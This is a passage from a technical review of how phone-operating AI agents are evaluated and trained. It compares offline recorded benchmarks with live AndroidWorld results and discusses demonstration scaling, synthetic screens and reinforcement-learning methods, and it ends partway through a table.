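Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *MobiBench*, tested M3A, this time with GPT-4.1, on 105 AndroidWorld tasks, both live and on recordings of those tasks. It completed 30.6% of the tasks live. On the recordings, where it had to get every step right to pass, it completed 16.2% when only the recorded action counted at each step and 34.0% when other valid actions counted too. Three people who read the logs of the live runs put the true rate at 32.3%.

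Counting only the demonstrator's route therefore roughly halved this agent's score. Across all 508 tasks in MobiBench, a step has 2.95 valid actions on average. The reduction was largest on long tasks (12 or more steps), where the agent passed none of the single-route tests but completed 23% of the tasks live.

This bias makes offline scores too low, so it can't explain why AppVLM-base did better on recordings than on a phone, but it may explain some of the reversals. A model trained on AndroidControl learns which of several good routes the annotators preferred, which raises its score on the in-domain test. GPT-4o has had no such training, so it loses points for choices that would do no harm on a live phone.

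The annotators also habitually waited after opening an app, and a model gets credit for copying that wait only in the offline test. Papoudakis and colleagues usually removed these waits from the later training data. The in-domain recordings average 5.4 steps, so a model that skipped one expected wait in every four recordings would lose nearly five points of step accuracy, which is the whole difference between AppVLM-base and the final AppVLM. The group calls this kind of rigid scoring a key factor in the decline but doesn't report how many of the lost points come from waits.

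### Every step starts from the right place

An offline test shows the model the demonstrator's screen at every step, so the model's mistakes don't carry over to the next step. In a recording of the file-naming task, a model that forgets to clear the old name gets that step wrong, but the next screen shows the box already empty. The model then types the right name and gets credit. If the recording has eight steps, it gets seven right and scores 88%. On a live phone, the old name would still be in the box, so the model would save the file under the wrong name and fail the task.

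MobiBench has the same weakness even though it accepts several routes. After each valid action, the test moves to the next step of the recorded route and rewrites the history as if the agent had followed that route. On the 16 AndroidWorld tasks with the most crowded screens, M3A passed 47.9% of the offline tests but completed only 14.6% of the tasks live. Im and colleagues explain that annotators tend to record short routes, so the test puts an agent that chooses a longer route back on the short one. The difference is only about five tasks, but a difference in this direction would make a weak agent look strong.

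The paper reports that MobiBench, the offline test, agrees with the human judges 94.7% of the time. That figure matches a comparison of their overall success rates (34.0% and 32.3%), so it doesn't show that MobiBench and the judges marked the same tasks as successful. Scores too high on some tasks can cancel out scores too low on others.

### Common steps dominate the average

Averaging accuracy over steps also gives little weight to a step that every task needs once. Im and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter models on MobiBench, then recalculated their scores without the steps that open the app or mark the task as finished.

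| Model | Steps right | Tasks passed | Steps right, without opening and finishing | Tasks passed, without opening and finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4% | 3.4% | 59.2% | 29.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 61.3% | 0% | 69.0% | 36.2% |
| UI-Genie-7B | 64.2% | 1.6% | 72.1% | 39.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 56.6% | 7.7% | 62.7% | 32.1% |

Leaving out those two kinds of step raised GUI-Owl's step accuracy by about 8 points and its task score by 36. In the same test, UI-Genie had the highest step accuracy and UI-TARS the lowest, but UI-TARS passed more tasks.

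Im and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models were trained on too few examples of opening an app and finishing a task, because each action occurs only once per task. That explanation doesn't fit AndroidControl well, where the fine-tuned PaLM 2S predicted opening an app better than any other action. Some of the failures may come from the test itself. GUI-Owl-7B passed nothing here but completed 56.7% of the cases in *AndroidFlux* from a clean start, so it can evidently open apps on a live phone, but perhaps in a way that MobiBench doesn't count as correct.

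### Errors in the recordings

Some of AndroidControl's recorded answers are also wrong. In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) picked out the test items that three strong models all failed. A language model diagnosed each item and proposed a correction, and human experts checked a large sample of the corrections. In one item, the goal is to find art about literature in the Artsy app. The search results are already on the screen, but the recorded action is a swipe to the left. Other items had unclear instructions or several valid actions.

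The corrections raised five models' scores with high-level instructions by 3 to 6 points. The paper's headline gain of about 15 points for Qwen3-VL-235B also reflects a looser rule for taps, which accepts any point inside the right element. Both Li and colleagues and the Huawei group already scored taps that way, so most of that gain doesn't apply to their results.

Even the smaller gain is probably overstated. Leung and colleagues reviewed only items that all three models failed, so a wrong label stayed in place if any of the three happened to match it. They are also unclear about how common the errors are. They write that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed, but also that the three types of error affect over 70% of samples, though the second figure may cover only the items they reviewed. Wrong labels mostly make models look worse than they are, so they don't explain why a model with a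 high offline score fails on a phone.

### What recorded tests are still good for

An offline test can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in a live score. *Imagine to Act* (Ning, Niu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on synthetic screenshots. The model's success rate on AndroidWorld, a live test, rose from 30.2% to 39.4%, but its step accuracy with high-level instructions on the corrected AndroidControl, an offline test, fell from 57.1% to 44.2%. The 8-billion-parameter version also improved live and got worse offline, but the 2-billion-parameter version improved on both.

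The 4-billion-parameter model's live score improved even though the model had become worse at finding elements on the screen. It located 64.7% of its targets, down from 77.0%, and for the smallest third of targets the figure fell from 67.5% to 46.7%. Ning and colleagues say that some of these errors matter less on a live phone, because Android accepts taps slightly outside a button and the agent can see when a tap has failed. Seeing failed taps probably helps more, since 97% of the wrong predictions were more than 50 pixels outside the target. A user would still notice the slower progress, and an unintended tap could do harm.

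Testing on unseen apps also gives some warning of the failure. Llama-3 beat M3A by 4.7 points on in-domain steps but trailed it by 3.3 points in unseen apps, and M3A was also ahead in the live results.

Recordings also take less work and time to use. According to Im and colleagues, AndroidWorld needs 17,458 lines of code to check its 116 tasks, and live testing takes about five times as long as offline testing. An app update can break the checks, so live benchmarks tend to use simple open-source apps. The recordings in AndroidControl include apps such as Amazon and Spotify, which would be hard to reset to the same state before every live run.

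Live scores also vary with the test set-up. When Yang and colleagues reran UI-TARS-1.5, the 7-billion-parameter version completed 26.4% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with the 33.0% its developers reported, and the 72-billion-parameter version completed 37.7%, compared with a reported 46.6%. The gap was much wider for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which completed 23.7% of AndroidWorld tasks when Ning and colleagues ran it with their own prompt, but 62.5% of the cases in *AndroidFlux*, which come from 104 of the same tasks.

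Offline scores are easier to repeat, but only under the same rules. AppVLM-base's 73.9% and the 70.8% that Li and colleagues report for PaLM 2S were probably scored under different rules. About a fifth of the steps in PaLM 2S's test are "terminate" steps, which it usually got wrong. AppVLM has no such action and presumably wasn't scored on it. Without those steps, PaLM 2S would score roughly 78%, above AppVLM-base.

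### Results that would expose the failure

The most useful addition would be a list of the AndroidWorld tasks an agent completed in each run. The task templates are public, so anyone could group the results by app, number of steps and required action. This would show whether a model that completes 22% of tasks is moderately reliable everywhere or handles little beyond settings toggles.

For offline tests, papers could report accuracy for each type of action, results on unseen apps, and the share of recordings in which the model got every step right. Li and colleagues report all three. Their accuracy is 70.8% for single steps but 21.3% for complete five-step recordings, and the lower figure is a much better warning of failure on harder tasks.

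Reporting why runs fail also helps. In the hard-task logs that Ning and colleagues examined, 41.2% of failed runs ran out of steps and 35.3% ended with the agent wrongly declaring success. Those percentages are consistent with 7 and 6 runs out of 17. Because AndroidWorld has so few hard tasks, researchers should report counts as well as percentages and repeat each task several times with different details.

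## Whether more or different demonstrations help

Li and colleagues built AndroidControl to measure how much a fine-tuned agent improves with more demonstrations. They trained PaLM 2S on random samples of 5 to 13,604 demonstrations using LoRA, a method that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. The table shows the model's step accuracy when given only the high-level instruction.

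| Demonstrations | In-domain | Unseen apps | Unseen tasks | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 26.4% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 30.6% | 29.9% | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.4% | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 50.2% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 57.4% |

More demonstrations helped on all four test sets, but they helped most in-domain. The gap between the in-domain and out-of-domain sets grew from about one point with 5 demonstrations to 11–13 points with all of them.

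Five demonstrations cover only a handful of apps, so almost every app in the in-domain test is also new to a model trained on them. The gap can therefore be small at the start even if the model generalises poorly. The full training set covers 769 apps, including most of those in the in-domain test.

The gap also depends on how many extra weights LoRA trains. Li and colleagues trained few on the three smallest samples and many more on the larger ones, but they also ran the full set with the smaller number. That model got 65.5% of in-domain steps right and averaged 58.9% on the three out-of-domain sets. Training more weights therefore raised accuracy by about five points in-domain but did not improve it on unfamiliar apps and tasks.

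As with third-party apps, describing each step to the model narrowed the final gap, here to 5 to 6 points.

Adding more examples to a prompt didn't help. On a sample of in-domain steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 41.8% right with 5 examples in its prompt and 39.5% with 100, while PaLM 2S fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations got 54.8%.

### How many demonstrations would be enough

Step accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, n. Fitting lines to the figures in the table, with the three out-of-domain sets averaged, gives:

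In-domain accuracy ≈ 17.8 + 12.9 × log₁₀(n)

Out-of-domain accuracy ≈ 21.2 + 9.4 × log₁₀(n)

Ten times as many demonstrations therefore add about 13 points in-domain and 9 points out-of-domain. Li and colleagues extended their own versions of these lines and estimate that 99% accuracy per step would take 2 million demonstrations in-domain and 150 million out-of-domain. An agent needs that accuracy to succeed on 95% of five-step tasks. AndroidControl's 20 annotators recorded about 15,000 demonstrations in a year. At that pace, they would need about 130 years to reach the first target and nearly 10,000 years to reach the second.

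These projections are very rough. The data end near 14,000 demonstrations, while the in-domain estimate is about 150 times that number and the out-of-domain estimate about 11,000 times. The out-of-domain line above uses the same published results but reaches 99% at about 200 million demonstrations instead of 150 million. The out-of-domain gains were also shrinking. Going from 10 to 100 demonstrations added 12 points, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 added only 7. If every further tenfold increase added 7 points, the model would need roughly ten billion demonstrations to reach 99%.

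In other ways the estimates are too pessimistic, because they ignore recovery from mistakes and alternative routes. Where several routes are equally good, no amount of data would let a model match the demonstrator 99% of the time, but it could still complete the task by a different route.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned only one model. They expect the pattern to hold for others, but a model whose earlier training covered more about apps might need far fewer demonstrations. One of the paper's smaller projections is inconsistent. For 95% step accuracy in-domain with low-level instructions, the main text gives 500,000 demonstrations and the conclusion gives 1 million. A line through the published results reaches 95% at about 470,000, so the main text is probably right.

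The estimates are too uncertain to plan a dataset around. The measured results are more useful, and they suggest that recording more tasks of the same kind improves an agent's performance in unfamiliar apps only slowly.

### Demonstrations from the test's own apps

A much smaller set of demonstrations can help a lot if it matches the test. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *AndroidLab*, a benchmark of 138 tasks in nine apps. They collected about 10,500 recordings, some made by people and some by models exploring on their own, but trained six open models on only the 726 from those apps. Average success rose from 4.6% to 21.5% (about 6 tasks to 30) for the text-only models and from 1.9% to 13.3% for the models that use screenshots. GPT-4o completed 31.2% without fine-tuning.

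The models scored so low before training that some of the gain may come from just learning to give valid commands. Training the same models on 726 recordings from other apps would show how much it mattered that the original recordings matched the test.

More recent studies mostly use a strong model instead of a person to demonstrate tasks, and keep the runs that succeed. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) made the data for *OpenMobile* in AndroidWorld's own emulator. They explored 20 apps with random actions and mapped the functions they found. A language model then wrote tasks that combine these functions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped carry them out. This produced about 2,800 demonstrations averaging 12.2 steps, more than twice AndroidControl's average.

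Supervised fine-tuning on this data raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate on AndroidWorld from 25.5% to 51.7%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 47.6% to 64.7%. Cheng and colleagues did not use the benchmark's instructions to create the training tasks. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical meaning, only 3.5% of the training instructions scored above 0.7 against any test instruction. Removing the most similar 10% of the training data barely changed the success rate, but removing the most similar 40% lowered it noticeably more than removing a random 40%.

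They explain that the larger cut removes core app functions from the training data. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the model memorised test tasks, but it also means the high scores depend on practice with the functions AndroidWorld tests. In a further analysis, the model did better on tasks whose functions the training data covered and worse on tasks that combine more functions.

A second dataset helps show how much the shared apps matter. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,332 demonstrations in MobileGym's simulated apps, then briefly trained it to escape loops. The table compares this model with the one trained on OpenMobile's data.

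| Qwen3-VL-8B | MobileGym | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.5% | 47.4% | 43.2% | 10.3% |
| With OpenMobile data | 13.7% | 64.7% | 51.5% | 17.7% |
| With MobileWeave data | 43.2% | 56.0% | 64.5% | 27.9% |

Each model leads on the benchmark that shares its training apps. On AndroidLab and MobileWorld, whose apps are mostly new to both, the MobileWeave model leads by 13 and 10 points. OpenMobile therefore probably leads on AndroidWorld mainly because it trained on that benchmark's apps. The comparison isn't exact, since the two groups used different demonstrators and only one added the training on loops.

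### More apps and more varied screens

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMobile-2*, tested variety by training models on 2,000 demonstrations each, drawn from 15, 25, 35, 45 or 53 apps, always including the same 15. Success in AndroidWorld apps that the model had not trained on rose from 60.7% with 15 training apps to 67.5% with 53. Success in the original 15 apps slipped from 73.7% to 71.4%, although their share of the data fell from 100% to 39%.

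The gap between familiar and unfamiliar apps therefore shrank from 13 points to 4 without any extra demonstrations. This is the most direct evidence that a narrow choice of apps causes some failures and that a wider choice can prevent them. AndroidWorld has only 20 apps, though, so probably few of them were unfamiliar.

AndroidControl already covers far more apps than this, so too little app variety can't be its main weakness. But it averages fewer than 18 demonstrations per app, and almost none of its apps are in AndroidWorld.

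Ning and colleagues varied the look of the screens instead. They trained an image-editing model on AndroidControl's screenshots, then used it to change the colours and icons of existing screens while keeping the layout and text, and to generate sequences of imagined screens for invented tasks. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on different mixtures of this synthetic data and real-app demonstrations from OpenMobile. The OpenMobile demonstrations overlap with the test because they use AndroidWorld's own apps.

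| Training data for Qwen3-VL-4B | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2% |
| Synthetic screens only | 39.4% |
| OpenMobile demonstrations only | 42.7% |
| OpenMobile and imagined tasks | 44.8% |
| OpenMobile and restyled screens | 47.4% |
| OpenMobile and both kinds of synthetic data | 48.3% |

Adding both kinds of synthetic data to the OpenMobile demonstrations raised the success rate by 5.6 points, or six to seven tasks. Restyled screens alone produced most of this gain, which suggests the model had relied too much on how the screens in its training data looked. Ning and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences, such as the one-task difference between the last two rows, mean little.

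The synthetic data helped on easy tasks (up 4.9 points) and medium ones (up 8.3), but success on hard tasks fell from 13.2% to 10.5%. Ning and colleagues suggest that imagined screens become less accurate over long sequences. They may be right, but the drop amounts to half a task out of 19 and could be due to chance.

### Tasks with linked parts

He and colleagues tested whether an agent that can do each part of a task can also do the whole task. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on single-goal tasks, then ran it eight times on each of these tasks and on tasks that combine two to four of them. For 253 of the combined tasks, the model could reliably do each part as a separate task, succeeding in at least six of the eight runs.

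The model completed these combined tasks 71.3% of the time, so combining familiar parts usually caused little trouble. But it completed 42 of the tasks in no more than two of eight runs, averaging 9.2% on this group. Task length alone doesn't explain such a low score. If the model completes each part at least 75% of the time, independently, it should complete even a four-part task at least about 32% of the time.

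He and colleagues then trained the model on 200 more demonstrations of combined tasks, none of which shared a part with the 42. In one version, the parts were linked, with a later step using something from an earlier one. For example, the agent might have to look up a meeting and use its name as the title of a new note. In the other version, the same parts were independent goals. The table shows the results of 336 runs of the 42 tasks.

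| Result | Single goals only | With 200 independent combinations | With 200 linked combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 9.2% | 40.8% | 60.1% |
| Skipped a goal | 60 runs | 12 | 13 |
| Acted on the wrong object | 75 runs | 60 | 30 |
| Carried over the wrong value | 38 runs | 33 | 20 |
| Finished one goal but never reached the next | 126 runs | 86 | 69 |

Training on any kind of combined task nearly stopped the model from skipping goals. It learned to act on the right object and carry information forward much better from linked tasks. Moving from one goal to the next was still its most common problem and accounted for about half of the remaining failures.

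Some of this improvement could come from having 200 more demonstrations, but another of their experiments kept the number fixed at 600. A model trained only on single-goal tasks completed 33.5% of MobileGym's tasks, and one trained only on combined tasks completed 33.8%. A model trained on an equal mixture of the two completed 38.0%.

How the researchers generated the tasks mattered even more. He et al. built their tasks from a map of what each app can do and which results can feed into which later steps. When a language model wrote tasks directly from the apps' code, an agent trained on 600 demonstrations scored only 29.2%. About 15% of those tasks repeated another task with a different object, such as asking for the notes on a second calendar event. On a measure that gives credit for partial progress, training on 600 demonstrations of the map-based tasks worked better than training on 1,000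 of the code-based ones.

### Demonstrations of recovery

Cheng and colleagues collect demonstrations that include recoveries from mistakes, which most demonstrations lack. They let a weaker model start each task, and when a monitoring model detects an unproductive step, it hands control to a stronger model. Training uses only the stronger model's actions, but the input history still contains the weaker model's mistakes. The method resembles DAgger, except that the expert steps in only when something goes wrong.

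This method gave 1.56 recoveries per demonstration, compared with 0.42 when the stronger model did everything. Success on AndroidWorld was 48.3% with the added recoveries and 44.8% without. Switching between the two models at random gave 45.1%, so the timing of the help seems to matter, though the margins of error are about half the size of these differences.

He et al. tried to stop agents from repeating an action that changes nothing. When their fine-tuned model got stuck in such a loop, GPT-6.1 Sol took one step to free it and then handed back control. Further training on these corrections raised the success rate from 53.4% to 56.0% on AndroidWorld and from 59.2% to 64.5% on AndroidLab. AndroidWorld runs with a loop fell from 12.0 to 6.7 per evaluation.

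These gains are smaller than those from matching the apps or combining goals, but they are encouraging because He and colleagues collected the corrections in MobileGym and saw fewer loops in other apps too.

### Balancing the mix

*UI-Mate* (2026), a paper by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent for desktop computers, notes that short tasks dominate many datasets because they are easy to produce. Long tasks, tasks across several apps and recoveries from errors are scarce because they are harder to set up and the models that generate demonstrations fail at them more often.

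The team sorts every training task into a tree with three levels: the app, a broad capability and a specific operation. The system generates more tasks for branches with too few demonstrations and samples less often from branches with too many. A branch with plenty of tasks but few successful runs may have faulty tasks or a faulty set-up. The team balances task length separately because a well-covered app may still have only short tasks.

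UI-Mate's 27-billion-parameter model completed 41.0% of a set of long office tasks, 17.7 percentage points more than the model it started from. That gain also reflects reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the balancing helped.

Researchers could also sample AndroidControl's longer recordings more often, but very few are as long as AndroidWorld's 20-step tasks, so a model that has to handle tasks that long would need new demonstrations.

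### Whether fine-tuning itself is the problem

Supervised fine-tuning can produce agents that do much more than toggle settings. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 9,900 demonstrations, fewer than AndroidControl provides, and raised its success rate on AndroidWorld from 54.3% to 72.8%. On MobileWorld, which has longer tasks, the rate rose from 12.8% to 38.5%. Further reinforcement learning raised the AndroidWorld rate only to 74.0%, and the MobileWorld rate did not change.

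Copies of test tasks in the training data are unlikely to explain this. Only 1.1% of the training instructions scored above 0.7 for similarity to an AndroidWorld task, and none scored above 0.9. But the training did include many of AndroidWorld's apps. On physical phones, a version also trained to use apps' built-in tools completed 48.9% of the tasks from one level of SPA-Bench, up from 25.5% before fine-tuning.

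The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 25.5% of AndroidWorld's tasks before Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it. That is slightly more than the Huawei group's Llama-3 completed after fine-tuning, although the two tests used different sets of tasks. After both Qwen models were trained on the same OpenMobile data, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 13 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

So the Huawei models' failures probably come more from narrow data and a weak starting model than from supervised fine-tuning itself. How much each contributes is unclear, because the newer studies changed several things at once. Their demonstrations are longer and often come from the apps used in the test. OpenMobile's demonstrations also include about 129 words of written reasoning at each step, which AndroidControl's recordings lack.

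Cheng and colleagues argue that older public datasets such as AndroidControl limit models to about 30% on AndroidWorld. The evidence for this limit is weak. One of their two examples, UI-S1, also used a form of reinforcement learning. The other, ScaleCUA-7B, scores 27.2% in their paper but 48.3% in a comparison by He and colleagues.

An experiment could separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model by fine-tuning an older and a newer model, each once on AndroidControl and once on an equal number of the newer demonstrations. It would then test all four resulting models in apps that neither dataset contains. No one appears to have published this comparison.

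## Training on the agent's own attempts

An agent can also make its own training data. It attempts tasks on a live phone, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and further training makes the successful actions more likely. If the agent practises in AndroidWorld, the data includes AndroidWorld's apps, short goals and pre-filled text boxes, as well as the screens that follow the agent's mistakes.

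### Keeping the attempts that succeed

Papoudakis and colleagues trained AppVLM this way, using a method called reinforced fine-tuning (RFT). They started with AppVLM-base, the model trained only on AndroidControl, and repeated these steps:

1. Run the model several times on each AndroidWorld task, with enough randomness in its choices that the attempts differ.
2. Keep the attempts that complete the task and discard the rest.
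3. Make further attempts at tasks with fewer than ten successes.
4. Delete actions that left the screen unchanged.
5. Duplicate the successes from tasks that still have fewer than ten, so that these tasks appear as often as the others.
6. Fine-tune the model on this data, then start again with the new model.

RFT uses the same loss as training on demonstrations, so it is supervised fine-tuning on a different dataset. It treats every remaining action in a successful attempt as correct. If the agent opened the wrong menu and then went back, training reinforces both the mistake and the recovery.

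After several rounds, the group returned to AppVLM-base and fine-tuned it on all the successful attempts. Success on the 82 tasks rose from 11.4% to 37.8%, or about 22 more tasks per run. Of these, 14 were easy, 7 medium and 1 hard. The share of the model's successes that were easy tasks fell from 89% to 71%, so practice helped with more than settings toggles.

The demonstrations still mattered. When the group trained the original pretrained model, PaliGemma, on the same attempts but not on AndroidControl, it completed 22.4% of the tasks, about 13 fewer per run than the final AppVLM. Even this model benefited indirectly from the demonstrations, because agents trained on AndroidControl had made the attempts. PaliGemma cannot operate a phone without further training, so it would have had few successes of its own to learn from.

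### Why successes favour easy tasks

Keeping only successful attempts tends to fill the training data with easy tasks. Suppose an agent gets 80% of steps right, never recovers from a mistake, and makes 20 attempts at each of two tasks. It will complete a three-step task about ten times and a fifteen-step task 0.7 times on average, with an almost even chance of never completing the longer one. Each success on the longer task contributes more steps, but the short task still supplies about three times as many training steps overall. Training on this data improves the agent most on the short task, which can make the next round of data more uneven.

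Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, measured this effect on maths problems with images. They repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on its own correct answers. The original problems were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but 51.1% of the correct answers came from the easiest level and almost none from the hardest. Over successive rounds, problems that the model always solved made up a growing share of the data. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) reports a similar loss of hard examples in language models. Neither paper tests phone agents, but the same thing should happen wherever a model succeeds at some tasks more often than others.

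Duplicating rare successes, as AppVLM does, is a partial remedy. When Guo and colleagues repeated correct answers until each solved problem appeared equally often, average accuracy rose from 41.0% to 42.8%. They warn that too much repetition makes the data less varied. Duplication also can't help with a task the agent has never completed.

The model from the fourth round did worse than the version retrained from AppVLM-base, but only by about two tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that AppVLM still overfitted to simpler tasks. This explanation is a guess, because the difference is so small and they don't break down the fourth round's score by difficulty.

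### Learning from failures as well

RFT discards failed attempts, and most of a weak agent's attempts fail. In *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (SoLS), Papoudakis and colleagues train Llama-3-8B on both successes and failures, again after fine-tuning it on AndroidControl. SoLS is a form of online reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model keeps learning from its live attempts.

For each action, SoLS calculates an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt went than expected:

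A = R − V(s)

R is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. V(s) is an estimate of the chance of success from the current screen, which the model learns alongside its actions. SoLS also calculates a ratio:

ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

This is the probability that the current model gives the action, divided by the probability it had when the agent took it. The update to the model's weights θ is then:

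- proportional to A · ρ · ∇ log π_θ(a | s), if A > 0 or 0.8 ≤ ρ ≤ 1.2
- zero otherwise

The term ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and a negative A reverses it. Suppose the agent gave a tap a probability of 50% and the attempt failed. Training can lower that probability to about 40%, and then updates from this attempt stop. There is no such limit if the attempt succeeded.

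The group limits the negative updates because making one action less likely makes every other output more likely, including text that isn't a valid command. The model also learns less from a failure than from a success, because a failure rules out one option without showing what would work.

V(s) always lies between 0 and 1, so A is positive at every step of a successful attempt and negative at every step of a failed one. The estimate therefore affects only the size of the update. If the estimated chance of success was 5%, a success has an advantage of 0.95. If it was 90%, the advantage is only 0.1. Unexpected successes therefore produce larger updates, which works against the bias towards easy tasks. But an expected failure has an advantage close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

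SoLS also replays earlier successes. For each task, it stores the 50 most recent steps from successful attempts, and it mixes 50 stored steps with every 100 new ones. Reusing steps saves time because each new step in the emulator takes four to five seconds. Training used about 200,000 steps over 15,000 attempts. Replay also lets SoLS train on a rare success again later.

The group compared SoLS with three other RL methods on its 80 AndroidWorld tasks. All started from the same fine-tuned model. "STR" marks those that use the replay method.

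| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 38.9% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 22.1% |
| PPO | 53.7% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 28.3% |
| A2C-STR | 52.8% | 17.9% | 2.1% | 32.1% |
| DigiRL-STR | 55.6% | 32.1% | 12.5% | 38.8% |
| SoLS-STR | 68.5% | 40.5% | 16.6% | 51.3% |

PPO, a standard RL method, limits updates after successes as well as failures, and here it ran without replay. Almost all of its improvement was on easy tasks, so live practice doesn't necessarily fix the failure on harder ones. DigiRL-STR, which trains only on steps with a clearly positive estimated advantage, did much better than PPO on medium tasks.

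A2C-STR is the most useful comparison because it treats successes exactly as SoLS does but does not limit updates after failures. It scored 19 points lower, which supports the group's view that unrestricted negative updates do harm. Replay also helped, since SoLS without it did only about as well as DigiRL-STR.

The reported overall score for SoLS, 51.3%, may be slightly too high. Its results by difficulty imply 116 successes in 240 attempts, or 48.3%. SoLS still ranks first by a wide margin. But each score comes from testing the same trained model three times, so the scores don't show how much the results would vary if the group trained the model again.

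About half of the improvement came from easy tasks and half from medium and hard ones, based on the counts for each difficulty. The gains were large in the Files, Maps and Markor categories and small in System.

### Practice after better demonstrations

In *MobileRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined live practice with a larger and more varied set of demonstrations. Just over a third of the recorded steps came from AndroidControl. The rest came from their own annotators and from successful attempts by models. They then fine-tuned the models on examples with written reasoning before starting RL.

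| AndroidWorld success after each stage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 50.2% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 56.8% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.0% | 80.2% |

Most of the improvement came before RL, which added 15 points to one model and 14 to the other. The results don't show how much recordings of people contributed, because the fine-tuning data also included models' successful attempts.

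MobileRL builds on GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. An agent with a 3.5% chance of success, as in the fifteen-step example, would fail all eight attempts about three quarters of the time.

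Xu and colleagues make three changes to reduce this waste. They replay successes with high advantages, which tend to come from hard tasks. They give shorter successes a higher reward, so a success that takes twice as many steps as the shortest one gets half the reward. They also sample a task less often if every attempt at it fails for two consecutive passes through the training tasks, and later remove it permanently.

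In tests with the Qwen model, success fell from 71.1% to 63.6% without replay, to 69.1% without the length adjustment and to 64.8% when failing tasks were not removed. Removing those tasks makes good use of limited practice time, but the agent then stops practising the hardest tasks. When they were kept, performance was still rising at the end of training, so a longer run might have made them worth keeping.

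### New details, new tasks and new apps

The AndroidWorld scores of AppVLM, SoLS and MobileRL don't show whether practice transfers to new tasks. All three agents practised on the task templates they were tested on, with different names, dates or other details. Lin and colleagues trained UI-Voyager the same way, on over 7,000 practice tasks. Gu and colleagues found that 38 of the 116 templates produce the same task every time, because they have no details to vary.

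To test transfer, Gu and colleagues divided AndroidWorld into practice and test tasks in three ways, keeping average difficulty almost equal. They trained UI-TARS-7B-SFT for 500 steps on each division, once with GRPO and once with PPO.

| What is new in the test | Practice tasks | Test tasks | Gain with GRPO | Gain with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 1,149 from 78 templates | 234 from the same templates | 21.8 points | 17.1 points |
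| Templates | 836 from 57 templates | 54 from 18 other templates in the same apps | 15.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Apps | 905 in 12 apps | 48 in 5 other apps | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |

Practice improved the model's performance in new apps, but by less than half as much as on familiar templates. On new templates and apps, test performance levelled off early while performance on the practice tasks kept improving, so more practice on the same tasks would probably not have closed the gap.

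The gain in new apps is only four more successes in 48 attempts, so its exact size is uncertain. The difference between new templates and new apps could also be due to chance. The live practice did not include these apps, but the model's earlier fine-tuning data may have included some of them.

After training, the model completed tasks from five new templates that it had failed before. These templates had something in common with the practice tasks. For example, the model had practised deleting recipes that use a certain ingredient by searching for that ingredient, and it then used search to find and delete three named recipes.

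The paper's abstract gives a larger gain of 26.1 points for unseen instances, alongside the 15.7 and 8.3 points for templates and apps. The larger figure comes from a separate run that lasted 2,000 training steps instead of 500 and started with easy tasks before gradually adding harder ones. Gu and colleagues also tested that model on all 116 templates, where success rose from 23.0% to 49.1%. The 21.8-point gain is the right one to compare with the gains for templates and apps.

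*MobileRL* also suggests that some practice carries over to other apps. Xu and colleagues report that their GLM model did best when it practised only in AndroidWorld, and that they list the best version of each model. Its score on AndroidLab, where most of the apps are different, rose from 45.0% to 53.6% during RL. This 8.6-point gain is close to the 8.3 points that Gu and colleagues found in new apps.

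### Practising in the new app

If practice transfers poorly to a new app, the agent could practise in that app too. Gu and colleagues took the model trained on 12 apps and gave it eight practice tasks in each of the five test apps, with 50 more training steps. Training a separate copy for each app raised success from 27.1% to 37.5%, or five more successes in 48 attempts. Training one copy on all five apps raised it by 6.3 points, or three more successes.

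The practice covered few tasks but may have included many attempts. If it used 16 attempts per training step, as the main experiments did, the total would be 800 attempts for each app. The practice tasks used the same templates as the test, so this experiment doesn't show that the agent learned the app in general.

*CoAdapt-GUI* tests that more directly by using different templates for practice and testing within each new app. It also uses Claude Opus 4.7 to compare the agent's successes and failures after each round and revise a set of written notes on procedures, common mistakes and ways to check the result. The agent, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, reads these notes as it works.

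| Method | Apps in familiar categories | Apps in new categories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
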